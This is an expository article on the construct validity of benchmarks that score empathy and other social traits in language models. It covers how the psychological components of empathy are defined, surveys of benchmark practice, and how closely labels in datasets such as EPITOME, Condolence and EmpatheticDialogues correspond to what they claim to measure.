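# Construct validity of benchmarks for empathy and other social traits in language models

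## How a benchmark turns a social trait into a score

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for such a model, with a rule for scoring its answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, companies quote the scores in announcements, and regulators and journalists treat them as evidence of what a model can do. Most benchmarks test skills with checkable answers, such as arithmetic. But people also turn to chatbots for comfort. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, cite a survey in which a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks for social traits, including empathy, personality and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others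 believe or want). It is much less obvious that the scores on these benchmarks have anything to do with the traits they are supposed to measure.

Psychologists call an attribute of this kind a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Empathy is postulated because observers cannot see it directly, so they infer it from behaviour such as a well-timed question or a hand on a shoulder. An observable response that serves as evidence for a construct is an indicator, and turning a definition into something people can observe, label or score is operationalisation.

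Height makes a useful contrast, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, work through in detail. Even height takes some decisions. Do shoes count? Does standing height matter for someone who uses a wheelchair? Once those are settled, each reading is the true height plus an error,

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n,$$

and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings closes in on $h$. Socioeconomic status has no ruler. A researcher can take income as a stand-in for it, but a thousand perfect readings of income are still readings of income. Empathy is in the same position. If raters happen to reward long and polite replies, hiring more raters yields a very precise estimate of length and politeness.

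### One item, from definition to claim

Suppose a team building an empathy benchmark defines empathy as "understanding another person's feelings and responding with care" and writes five hundred messages from imaginary users. In one, a woman writes that her father moved into a care home last week and that she keeps driving past his old house. The model replies that it is sorry, that this must be very hard, and that many families find a carers' support group helpful. A rater, asked only "How empathic is this reply, from 1 to 5?", gives it a 4. The team averages the ratings for all the replies, gets 4.3, and announces that the model is more empathic than a rival that scored 4.1.

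The team's definition can cause problems because it combines understanding and care without setting how much each counts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a reply can identify a feeling correctly but convey no warmth, or sound warm but misread the situation. Two raters who agree on the definition could still disagree on how to score each of these replies.

The score also depends on the situation. This one is fairly good because the woman never names her feeling, so the model has to work it out. Had she asked for the care home's visiting hours, a plain answer would have been right, and a low rating would not have been evidence about the model's empathy. The reply is also only one of many the model might have produced, and a small change in the instructions could yield another. If the message, or something close to it, was in the training data, the model may be repeating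 a reply from that data.

The support group is difficult to label. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) counts unsolicited advice against a reply, drawing on earlier research about what makes people feel heard. A rater who thinks good support is practical will count the same advice in the reply's favour. A single rating from 1 to 5 doesn't show whether the advice raised or lowered the score.

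Averaging then hides the spread, because a score of 4.3 could come from a model that is decent everywhere or from one that is usually excellent and occasionally cruel. Without an estimate of uncertainty, readers can't tell whether the gap of 0.2 between the two models is due to chance. The last step turns some raters' judgments of five hundred pieces of text into a claim about what the model is like.

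### Four levels between an idea and a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate these steps using a scheme adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The scheme starts with the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word like "empathy", including contradictory meanings. Narrowing this produces a systematised concept, an explicit definition that also specifies which observable things count and how they combine. The third level is the measurement instrument, which consists of the annotation guidelines, raters, classifiers and scoring rules. Applying the instrument to a set of data gives the measurements.

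The invented team wrote a one-sentence definition and then went straight to its question for the raters. Wallach and colleagues think this is typical of machine learning, where researchers often appear to go directly from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both gave only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding of the word, for instance when deciding whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

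The second level would also require specific indicators and a rule for combining them. For text that demeans a social group, Wallach and colleagues list patterns such as equating the group with an animal or a disease, then count each pattern in an output and add up the counts. An empathy team could check whether the reply names the unspoken feeling and whether it offers unrequested advice, but simple addition is unlikely to be the right way to combine these indicators.

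One benefit is that people outside machine learning can join the argument. A bereavement counsellor can dispute a list of behaviours much more easily than a scoring script. Faults are also easier to locate. If two people disagree about whether advice is unempathic, they disagree about the concept. If they agree that it is, but raters keep overlooking the advice, the fault is in the instrument.

### What counts as evidence

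Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it names. For Cronbach and Meehl, the issue arises whenever investigators have no single criterion that they accept as fully defining the quality they want to measure. They imagine a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation can be used to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. But anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, since X might measure academic ambition. In Cronbach and Meehl's further imaginary results, X correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale, .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes the ambition explanation look weak.

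Later writers have names for the different kinds of evidence in play here:

- Content evidence concerns coverage. The items and labels should take in what the definition names and leave out what it excludes. Five hundred messages about grief would miss empathy with someone who is angry or embarrassed.
- Convergent evidence is agreement with other, already validated measures of the same construct.
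- Discriminant evidence is the lack of close agreement with measures of something else. An empathy score that rises and falls with politeness, or with word count, fails here.
- Predictive evidence is success in forecasting something outside the test that ought to go with the construct, such as whether a distressed person is calmer afterwards.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted investigators to state a test's degree of validity rather than certify it as valid, and showed how rough the estimate usually is. In one example, a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If it correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least $.40^2$, or 16%, of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it correlates .60 with a laboratory task that draws partly on creativity, then $.60^2$, or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. The relevant share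 then lies somewhere between 36% and 84%.

That 1955 article discusses empathy as an example of failed measurement. Many studies of the period had scored a judge's empathy by how well the judge predicted the questionnaire answers of a person observed only briefly. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on attributes of the judge that influenced the judge's view of any individual, so a high score was not evidence of skill at reading that particular person.

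Wallach and colleagues argue that validity depends on the purpose of the measurement and the population it covers, so researchers need to check an instrument again when they use it in a new setting. For example, an empathy questionnaire validated on people needs new checks before it is used on a language model.

### Three readings of an empathy score

The sentence "this model is more empathic" has at least three meanings. It could mean that the model has a stable disposition that would also show outside the test, that readers judge its text to communicate empathy, or that the people who receive its replies feel understood. Psychologists have long made similar distinctions about people. Barrett-Lennard's model of empathy, as summarised in *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses*, distinguishes sensing another person's experience (empathic resonance) from communicating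 that understanding (expressed empathy) and from the other person's perception of it (received empathy).

In people, feeling empathy and expressing it seem to be almost unrelated. Kumar and colleagues had 968 participants fill in two short measures of their own trait empathy and then comfort a language model that was playing someone in trouble. A language-model judge scored what the participants wrote. Self-reported empathy explained between 0.0% and 0.4% of the variation in the scores. The participants' impressions of their own performance were little better: 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", and the judge agreed for 9%. Self-report is a weak measure of a trait, and the distressed partner was a simulation, so the result does not prove that feeling and expression are unrelated, but it does make it unsafe to infer even a human's disposition from well-written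 text. The inference is less safe still for a language model because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, a system can produce caring language while only predicting text.

The second and third readings also diverge, though the evidence is mixed. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described their own emotional situations and received replies written by AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when the label named a human author. The review article *AI-Generated Empathy* finds that, across recent work, people rate AI-written language higher for empathy but rate text lower when they believe an AI wrote it.

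Festor and colleagues found a much weaker effect of the label. In the first of their two experiments, 641 people rated relationship advice addressed to someone else. The label made no significant difference, although average ratings were consistently slightly lower under the AI label. The actual author mattered more. GPT-4's text scored 4.08 out of 5 for detecting the person's emotional state, against 3.56 for human text. It also scored higher for apparent motivation to help, but not for seeming to share the person's emotions. One plausible reason for the conflict with Rubin and colleagues is that these raters were bystanders, who can judge a text on its wording, whereas a person in distress may also care who is answering. The studies differ in other ways too, and neither team tested that explanation directly.

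In the medical study *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' and oncologists' ratings of the oncologist's empathy correlated at only .12. Patients' ratings were associated with their anxiety after the consultation and with their satisfaction, while the oncologists' own ratings were associated with neither. This is predictive evidence for the recipient's view, at least in that setting. *SENSE-7* (2025), a dataset of conversations between people and language models, likewise records users' own perceptions of the model's empathy. The invented benchmark uses a hired rater, so it supports the second reading at best.

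### How often benchmark authors do this work

*Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), is the broadest survey of current practice. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with the model GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark, and answered a list of questions about each.

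| What the experts looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| The article defines what it measures | 78.2% of benchmarks |
| The definition given is contested | 47.8% of definitions |
| The article treats the phenomenon as a composite of parts | 61.2% of benchmarks |
| The article offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of benchmarks |
| The results include uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of benchmarks |

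The second row shows percentages of the definitions, not of all the benchmarks. Of all the benchmarks, about 37% had a contested definition and another 22% had none. This fits Branford and Kraft's (2026) summary in *The Benchmark Trap* that more than half rest on contested definitions or on none.

The first row deserves some caution because two reviewers who independently coded a sample of 46 articles agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether an article defined its phenomenon. Coin-flipping would give 50% on a yes-or-no question. On the team's chance-corrected scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.07. Agreement was better but still low on whether a definition was contested (0.32) and whether an article gave validity evidence (0.31), against an average of 0.52 over all 30 questions. Experts evidently differ about what counts as a definition. Bean, Hafner and colleagues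 wrote in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers, that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, presumably by a stricter standard. The general finding that validation is thin probably still holds, but the percentages are not reliable to a decimal place.

The percentages also don't show whether a particular benchmark is valid, because the experts coded what authors reported. A team may choose excellent items without defining the construct, or define it carefully, discuss validity, and still end up measuring verbosity. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It is also a poor match for empathy, since 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching to a known answer and only 13.0% used human ratings. The difficulties of rating a comforting reply therefore barely affect the totals.

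Judging a benchmark means going through it step by step, as Bean and colleagues do for GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. They conclude that it is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, though scores have become somewhat inflated over time because the problems were probably in the models' training data. They are less satisfied with the scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

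## Defining the trait finely enough to measure it

Real teams have often defined empathy no more precisely than the invented team in the previous section, which used a single sentence. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, reviewed how researchers in that field define and measure empathy. Most of the work loosely treats it as an ability to understand someone's feelings and respond appropriately. Psychologists divide empathy into smaller parts.

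### What empathy divides into

Lahnala and colleagues call the person in the situation the target and the person reacting to it the observer. Emotional empathy is the observer's emotional reaction to the target, and cognitive empathy is the observer's inference about what the target thinks and feels. Emotional empathy arises largely automatically, while cognitive empathy takes deliberate effort, though each affects the other. A person can be stronger in one than the other. *Empathy*, a review of definitions by Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), cites research in which autistic people often have trouble with cognitive empathy but average levels of emotional empathy, and psychopathic people show the opposite pattern.

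Lahnala and colleagues separate three feelings within emotional empathy that language technology researchers tend to treat as one. Sympathy is sorrow and concern about what the target is going through now. Tenderness is the warm feeling that someone vulnerable or defenceless arouses, and it relates to their long-term needs. Compassion is broader and includes a wish to protect or help. An observer might feel sympathy for the woman whose father has just moved into a care home, because her week has been awful, and tenderness for her father, who will need care for the rest of his life. An observer who felt compassion would also want to help.

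Psychologists also have terms for states that resemble empathy but are distinct from it. Emotional contagion is catching a feeling without realising that it came from someone else. "Mimpathy" is imitating an emotion without having it. The term would fit a chatbot that writes "I'm heartbroken for you" without feeling anything.

Cognitive empathy centres on perspective-taking, in which the observer forms an idea of the target's point of view. The observer can also reach this understanding in other ways, such as reading a face or remembering a similar event. Empathic accuracy is how correct the resulting inference is. An observer can try hard to take someone's perspective and still get it wrong, so effort and accuracy need separate measures. Psychologists measure accuracy by asking targets what they were actually thinking and feeling, then comparing this with the observer's guess. Lahnala and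 colleagues knew of no research on language technology that had tried this method. A hired rater is a poor substitute for the target, because the rater also has to guess the target's state.

One example comes from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling. A patient recovering from a heart attack admits to being scared by pain, and the counsellor answers, "It reminds you of your heart attack." The reply doesn't name a feeling or express sorrow. A rater looking for warmth might give it a low score, although it shows that the counsellor has worked out where the fear comes from.

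Wondra and Ellsworth's appraisal theory of 2015, as Lahnala and colleagues summarise it, breaks perspective-taking down further. An appraisal is a judgement about a situation that shapes how a person feels about it. The theory has six, which the care-home example can illustrate:

| Appraisal | What the observer has to work out | A plausible answer for the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | How good or bad is the situation for her? | Bad |
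| Anticipated effort | How much work will it take to deal with? | A lot, if she has to clear his house |
| Anticipated control | How much can she change? | Little about her father's health |
| Responsibility | Does she hold herself or others responsible? | She may blame herself for the move |
| Attentional activity | How surprising is it? | Not very, if he had been declining for years |
| Certainty | How sure is she of what is happening or will happen? | Unsure whether he will settle |

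On this view, an observer's empathy depends on how many appraisals the observer makes and how closely the response matches the target's real feelings. "I'm sorry, this must be very hard" covers pleasantness and perhaps effort. A reply that gently asks whether the target feels guilty also covers responsibility, but it is less accurate if the target feels no guilt.

### Disagreement inside psychology

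Psychologists have no agreed definition of empathy for a benchmark team to copy. Cuff and colleagues collected 43 definitions, and class eight as purely emotional, six as purely cognitive and seventeen as both. They also list eleven that fail to separate empathy from sympathy. Psychologists also disagree about whether the observer must feel the same emotion as the target, whether empathy is a stable trait or varies with the situation, and whether it includes behaviour.

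Some of these disputes would change a benchmark's scores. Cuff and colleagues distinguish feeling *as* another person does, which they call empathy, from feeling *for* that person, which they call sympathy and exclude. Lahnala and colleagues cite their review but count sympathy, tenderness and compassion as emotional empathy, and don't require the observer's emotion to match the target's. "I'm worried about you" would therefore count as emotional empathy under Lahnala and colleagues' definition but not under Cuff and colleagues'.

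Behaviour is an even bigger problem, since a rater can see only a language model's text. Cuff and colleagues define empathy as an emotional response and deliberately exclude what the observer goes on to do. If that definition is applied strictly, no rating of a chatbot's replies could measure empathy. Cruz, Grilo and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a Portuguese psychologist's empathy scale*, argue for a behavioural component alongside the emotional and cognitive ones, because a psychologist's understanding may do a client little good if it is never communicated. According to Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, empathy in health care typically means understanding a patient's emotional experience without sharing it, and communicating that understanding. A rater could at least find the communicated understanding in a reply.

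*Are we really measuring empathy?* (Coll, Viding and colleagues, 2017) points out that even "sharing another person's feeling" combines two processes, identifying the emotion and sharing it, and proposes measuring them separately. Let $s$ be the target's state, $\hat{s}$ the state the observer takes the target to be in, and $e$ the observer's own emotion. Identification is how close $\hat{s}$ is to $s$, and sharing is how close $e$ is to $\hat{s}$. A test that compares $e$ with $s$ gives a low score to someone who mistakes grief for anger and becomes angry, even though that person shared the emotion they perceived and only identified it wrongly.

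Researchers don't always measure empathy as they define it. In *Empathy present and future*, Hall and Schwartz (2019) examined how psychologists and others had used the concept since 2001. Their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology covers more than 400 articles. Some articles defined empathy by a single element, others by five or six, and some not at all. Almost half the time, the definition did not fully match the measure.

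Mark Davis's measure of empathy is much more specific than his definition of it. In 1983 he defined empathy as "a reaction to the observed experiences of another", which is broad enough to include gloating. His Interpersonal Reactivity Index, one of the most widely used empathy questionnaires, divides its 28 items into four subscales: perspective-taking, empathic concern, personal distress and fantasy.

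### The 2022 review of language research

Lahnala and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, for the string "empath". This turned up 90 papers. They discarded those that mentioned empathy only in passing, which left 69, and added some relevant work from elsewhere. They then coded 48 papers in two ways. One code recorded how a paper described empathy:

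| Code | Description of empathy | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | None | 8 |
| D1 | None, but the task or system implies a rough idea | 10 |
| D2 | Vague, or blurred with another concept | 10 |
| D3 | No definition, but a careful account of related behaviours | 3 |
| D4 | Short, and faithful to a psychological theory | 9 |
| D5 | Thorough and based on theory | 8 |

The other recorded how the authors labelled or evaluated it:

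| Code | Evaluation of empathy | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Automatic only, or no human evaluation | 4 |
| E1 | Labels for who seeks and who provides empathy | 2 |
| E2 | Labels from a shortcut, such as which forum a message came from | 4 |
| E3 | One label or rating, with no account of what it covers | 8 |
| E4 | One label or rating, emotional empathy only | 19 |
| E5 | One label or rating, emotional and cognitive empathy | 3 |
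| E6 | Several items, emotional and cognitive empathy | 8 |

Eighteen of the 48 papers (38%) gave no description of empathy, and ten more gave a vague one. The share without a description is higher than the 22% without a definition in Bean and colleagues' broader survey, although the two teams coded different things. Thirty papers relied on a single label or rating. Some of the shortcuts under E2 were only distantly related to empathy. For example, one study used the language style of the supposedly more empathetic of two Myers-Briggs personality types as a stand-in for empathy.

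Lahnala and colleagues found that papers with theory-based definitions of empathy (D4 and D5) often still evaluated it with a single rating of emotional empathy. Seventeen papers had such definitions, but only 11 in the whole sample evaluated both kinds of empathy, so at least six of the 17 did not. For example, the review lists a 2021 dialogue system by Sabour and colleagues under both thorough definitions and single emotional ratings. For such ratings, raters typically judged whether a reply showed understanding of the target's feelings, and often whether it was appropriate, but their instructions did not explain what would make a reply inappropriate.

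These counts depend on the sample and on judgement. Lahnala and colleagues left out 14 papers from a shared task, a competition in which every team used the same dataset. They class that dataset under E4, so including the papers would have raised the E4 share from 19 of 48 to 33 of 62. The coding is also inconsistent in places, since they count three papers under D3 but name four as examples. The broad pattern would stay the same if a few papers changed category.

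It describes the field in 2022, and the literature has grown since. Howcroft and colleagues found 42 arXiv preprints from 2020 with "empathy" or a related adjective in the title or abstract, and 328 from 2025. The closest later counts of methods come from health care. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a 2025 review, covers 15 studies, of which 11 used a single-item scale. One scored cognitive and emotional empathy separately, and one used a validated questionnaire, the ten-item CARE measure. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, also found a mixture of single ratings and the CARE measure. These reviews suggest that single ratings are still common, though they can't replace a recount of language research. Howcroft and colleagues plan a larger review for 2027. It will exclude studies that rate empathy without defining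 it or describing what the system does to convey it, so it won't show how common such studies are.

### The argument for a finer definition

Granularity is how finely a definition divides a construct into named components and behaviours. One reason to want more of it is that it helps a team choose items. Suppose a team's only definition of empathy is "understand feelings and respond appropriately", and someone proposes four questions for the raters: whether the reply matches the user's mood, asks the user anything, offers practical help, and is polite. Any of these could be part of responding appropriately, so the team has no grounds for rejecting one and can't tell whether a fifth is missing. Politeness is a realistic example, because Lahnala and colleagues found work that associated empathy with politeness and courtesy.

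If the definition can't determine which items belong in the benchmark, the usual validity checks don't work. Content evidence requires items that cover what the definition includes and nothing else, and discriminant evidence depends on distinguishing empathy from other traits. A strong correlation between empathy scores and politeness would normally count against a benchmark, but a team that never separated the two can reply that politeness is part of empathy, and can dismiss any other unfavorable result the same way.

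Many teams have settled on scoring emotion matching, in which a system detects that the user is sad and replies in a similar tone. Good listeners may not do this. Lahnala and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xie and Pu in which empathetic listeners often responded to sadness or anger with questions instead of a similar or opposite emotion. A benchmark that rewards matching could give those listeners low scores.

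Naming the components gives the team a way to decide. Asking for the woman's own view of the move belongs under perspective-taking. Politeness belongs under none of the components, so the team can drop it or measure it separately as a check. To place practical help, the team must decide whether the definition includes behaviour. When 12 psychologists reviewed a draft questionnaire by Cruz and colleagues, five asked whether the item "I feel disgusted by some of the clients' accounts" was meant to be emotional or cognitive. They would have had no reason to ask this under a one-line definition of empathy. The researchers replaced the item with one about feeling embarrassed and another about avoiding the client's point of view.

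Separate scores can also reveal differences that a total hides. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a recurring finding that language models do better on tests of cognitive empathy than of emotional empathy, though it is unclear what an emotional test means for a model. *Quantitative Assessment of Intersectional Empathetic Bias and Understanding* (Formánek and Sotolář, 2024) gives a small example in which two measures rank two models differently. The first measure asked the models to pick, from five replies, the one that showed the deepest understanding of a speaker. Llama-3.1-8B was right 29% and 35% of the time on two conversation templates, and Zephyr-gemma 1% and 10%, while guessing would give 20%. The second measure automatically scored the empathy of freely written replies from 0 to 2, and Zephyr-gemma led by 0.79 to 0.54 and by 1.60 to 0.91. Two templates are too few to rank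 the models, and Formánek and Sotolář suspect that Zephyr-gemma scored higher on the second measure partly because it role-played less.

Deciding where to stop dividing is harder. Innamorati, Ebisch and colleagues (2019), in *A bidimensional measure of empathy*, started with 75 questionnaire items and retained two factors, vicarious experience and intuitive understanding. *The Varieties of Self-Reported Empathic Tendencies*, a dissertation by Brett Murphy, splits emotional contagion alone into catching positive feelings and catching negative ones. Each further division requires more items and more work from raters, as well as statistical tests to check whether the extra scores measure different things. A sensible rule is to divide a component when its parts would need different items or lead to different decisions. For a bereavement chatbot, distinguishing between recognising grief and giving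 unwanted advice is much more useful than scoring how well it shares joy.

### Whether to drop the word

Hall and Schwartz go further than asking for components and would, for many purposes, replace "empathy" with narrower labels for what a study measures. In many cases, they see "no added theoretical or empirical value" in the broader term. Researchers who test whether a model identifies an unspoken emotion would then report emotion identification. If they also call the model empathic, they have no further data to support that claim, and readers may take it to mean that the model is also kind.

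Everyday usage does little to settle what "empathy" means. In a study they describe for SPSP, Hall, Schwartz and Duong asked more than 500 people what empathy was. Participants rated a list of behaviours and tendencies, and their ratings fell into four separate groups: kindness, reading people correctly, taking their perspective, and becoming anxious under stress. People who counted one of these as empathy were only slightly more likely to count another, except that those who counted reading people also tended to count taking their perspective. When participants defined empathy in their own words, nobody mentioned anxious reactivity, although researchers commonly include it and Davis's personal distress subscale measures something similar. Because the study covers only what people mean by the word, it doesn't show whether people who are good at perspective-taking also tend to be kind.

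Cuff and colleagues instead conclude from the confusion that researchers should agree on one definition so they can compare results. Håkansson Eklund (2021) thinks this is already happening, and finds four themes in most accounts: understanding, feeling, sharing, and keeping self and other distinct. But the health-care definition excludes sharing, and much of the research on empathy in AI is about health care. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* defines empathy as requiring an emotional state similar to the other person's, and treats compassion as a separate concept. So researchers still disagree about which of the themes are necessary.

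As a compromise, Davis and his co-authors would keep "empathy" as an umbrella term but use narrower terms, such as perspective-taking or vicarious affect, for research claims, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. They warn against the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things differ because their names do. Hall and Schwartz's proposal addresses the jingle fallacy but could make the jangle fallacy worse if every team invents its own labels. Keeping the umbrella term also helps researchers find each other's work.

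Some broader concept is also worth keeping because the components have to work together. Suppose model A identifies the user's feeling but is cold in 50 of 100 replies, and misreads the feeling but is warm in the other 50. Model B is both accurate and warm in 50 replies and neither in the rest. Each model scores 50% for accuracy and 50% for warmth, but only model B ever gives the woman with the father in a care home a reply that is both accurate and warm. A team could detect this difference by also reporting how often accuracy and warmth occur in the same reply.

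For benchmarks, Davis's compromise seems the better choice. The title can keep the word "empathy" to show what the research is about, while each score is named after the component it measures. Hall and Schwartz's objection still applies to a total score labelled "empathy", unless the team explains why those components belong together and how much each counts.

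## Matching labels and situations to the components

Naming each score after a component helps only if the score measures that component. In their 2022 review, Lahnala and colleagues attributed low construct validity to missing or abstract definitions, but a dataset can have a detailed definition and still label something else. Correspondence is how directly a measure's labels or items map onto the components its definition names.

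In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) rated 18 tasks from nine English-language datasets, where each task is to predict one kind of label from a piece of text. Two members of the team scored each task from 1 to 5 for correspondence, which is how well the labels match the defined construct. A 1 means the labels don't capture the construct even indirectly. A 3 means they clearly reflect it but leave parts out, lump parts together or rely on shaky methods. A 5 means they map directly onto its individual facets. The two raters also assessed each task's granularity and its conduciveness, which is how much occasion the situation gives for empathy to show in language.

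### Where the labels come from

The Condolence dataset has a very detailed definition but a crude label. It contains 1,004 expressions of condolence from Reddit. Two annotators trained on the six appraisals described earlier considered all six for each condolence but recorded only a single rating from 1 to 5. Both of Lahnala and colleagues' raters gave the dataset 5 for granularity and 2 for correspondence. Readers cannot tell from a condolence's rating of 2 whether its writer misjudged how surprising the loss was or overlooked that the bereaved person felt responsible.

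EPITOME, which uses replies from mental health forums on Reddit, separates three mechanisms. Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations communicate an inferred understanding of the person's feelings and experiences, and explorations are questions about what the post leaves unstated. Onlookers grade each mechanism as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). In practice, the grades for interpretation are nearly binary, with 52.5% of replies graded 0, 43.7% graded 2 and only 3.8% graded 1. These grades measure how strongly a reply communicates an interpretation, not whether the interpretation is right. EPITOME gets 3 for correspondence.

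The motivational interviewing dataset, also from Reddit, shows how much the choice of labels alone can change the correspondence score. Experts marked sentences with 14 counsellor behaviours, such as asking an open question, reflecting what the person said, or advising without permission. Predicting these behaviours gets 4 for correspondence. Nine of the behaviours count as following the principles of motivational interviewing and five as departing from them, so the same data can also be given a yes-or-no label. Predicting that label averages only 2.5. It groups giving information with reflections that show the counsellor has understood.

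The labels in the News dataset come from the writers' reports of their own feelings, not from ratings of the text. Participants read an upsetting news article and filled in Batson's Empathic Concern – Personal Distress Scale, a questionnaire with several items. They then wrote a short essay about the article, and the researchers labeled it with the writer's questionnaire scores for empathic concern and distress. The empathy score averages 4.5 for correspondence.

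EmpatheticDialogues is widely used to train chatbots to be empathetic, but it has no empathy label. In each conversation, one participant described a time when they felt a given emotion, then told the story to a listener who hadn't seen the emotion or the description. The dataset records the emotion, so a model that predicts it is doing emotion recognition. Lahnala and colleagues give this task a score of 1 for correspondence. Other researchers later labelled parts of the dataset with nine intents behind the listeners' responses, including acknowledging, consoling and suggesting, and twelve intents behind their questions, including expressing concern and passing judgement. Lahnala and colleagues give both sets of intents a 5.

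These scores compare the labels with each dataset's own definition, so a high score is easier to get in some cases. For the response intents, the list of labels is more or less the definition, so the two could hardly fail to match. The most common intent is questioning, at 32.5% of labels, and the label alone doesn't show whether a question was empathic. The News definition covers warm, compassionate feelings and distress, so its labels can match it well without recording whether the writer understood anyone. A team therefore has to check both how well the labels match the definition and what the definition covers.

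### Direct, abstract and adjacent labels

Lahnala and colleagues sort the tasks into three classes by their labels. Direct labels record components or behaviours that the definition names. Abstract labels summarise the construct as a broader rating or category. Adjacent labels record something related to empathy, such as an emotion. The numbers below are averages of the two raters' scores.

| Task | Who supplies the label | Class | Granularity | Correspondence | Conduciveness |
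|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: empathy | The writer | Direct | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| EmpatheticDialogues: response intents | Onlookers | Direct | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Motivational interviewing: behaviours | Experts | Direct | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Condolence | Trained onlookers | Abstract | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| EPITOME, each mechanism | Onlookers | Abstract | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Motivational interviewing: adherence | Experts | Abstract | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
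| EmpatheticDialogues: emotion | The person telling the story | Adjacent | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The classes came out of a few hours of discussion, and some placements are debatable. In a dataset of conversations about the News articles, onlookers rated from 1 to 5 how far a speaker put themself in the victim's shoes. Lahnala and colleagues class this as direct, although it is a single outside rating like Condolence's. The question at least refers to a specific component, perspective-taking. But EPITOME's labels also refer to specific components, and Lahnala and colleagues class them as abstract because onlookers grade them on a three-point scale. It is better to treat the distinction between direct and abstract as a matter of degree.

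An invented example shows what the classes mean for a benchmark. The woman who keeps driving past her father's old house after his move to a care home gets two replies. Reply A is "I'm so sorry. My heart goes out to you and your dad." Reply B is "It sounds as if part of you still expects to find him there. What goes through your mind when you drive past?" A rater asked only how empathic each reply is could reasonably give both a 3, because A is kind but generic and B is perceptive but a little cool.

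| Label | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating (1 to 5) | 3 | 3 |
| Emotional reaction (0 to 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Interpretation (0 to 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Exploration (0 to 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Counsellor behaviour | Support | Complex reflection, open question |
| Adheres to motivational interviewing | Yes | Yes |
| Emotion in the woman's message | Sadness | Sadness |

EPITOME's grades for the two replies differ on all three components, and the counsellor behaviours differ too. The overall rating, the yes-or-no label and the emotion label are the same for both replies, so a company that wanted its chatbot to ask more and console less would learn nothing from those three measures.

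Formánek and Sotolář found something similar when they compared two models. On one conversation template, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.56 for exploration against Zephyr-gemma's 0.19, while Zephyr-gemma scored higher on emotional reactions. These scores came from a small language model trained on EPITOME's labels, which is one way an old dataset and its faults carry over into the evaluation of newer systems. Lahnala and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lee and others which found that models trained to identify empathy tend to ignore what the support seeker wrote. Such a model could give a high score to a confident interpretation of the wrong problem.

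Formánek and Sotolář's framework also has a gap between definition and measure. They define emotional empathy using Coll and colleagues' idea of sharing. But a language model has no emotion they can inspect, so they use a lexicon to score the words in the user's message and the reply for pleasantness, intensity and dominance. A reply rates higher when its scores are closer to the message's. They call these measures unreliable because they are indirect. A calm reply to a panicking user would score badly, though it may be what the user needs.

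### Whose view the label records

The News labels come from the writer, while the labels in Condolence, EPITOME and the motivational interviewing data come from onlookers. Lahnala and colleagues consider the writer's own answers closer to the construct than an onlooker's judgement. That is reasonable if the construct is what a person felt while reading about someone else's suffering. The writer's answers are less useful for a benchmark of chatbot replies, which usually concerns expressed or received empathy. An onlooker can judge what a reply communicates, but might admire reply B for its insight when the woman finds it intrusive.

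AttuneBench takes its labels from the recipient. People held 200 multi-turn conversations with a language model, reported their mood before and after, and annotated each turn. Other models then read the conversations and predicted those annotations. Psychologists measure empathic accuracy in a similar way. *Introducing AttuneBench* argues that only the participant knows what they felt and what kind of response they wanted, so onlookers, language-model judges and pre-written answers are all proxies.

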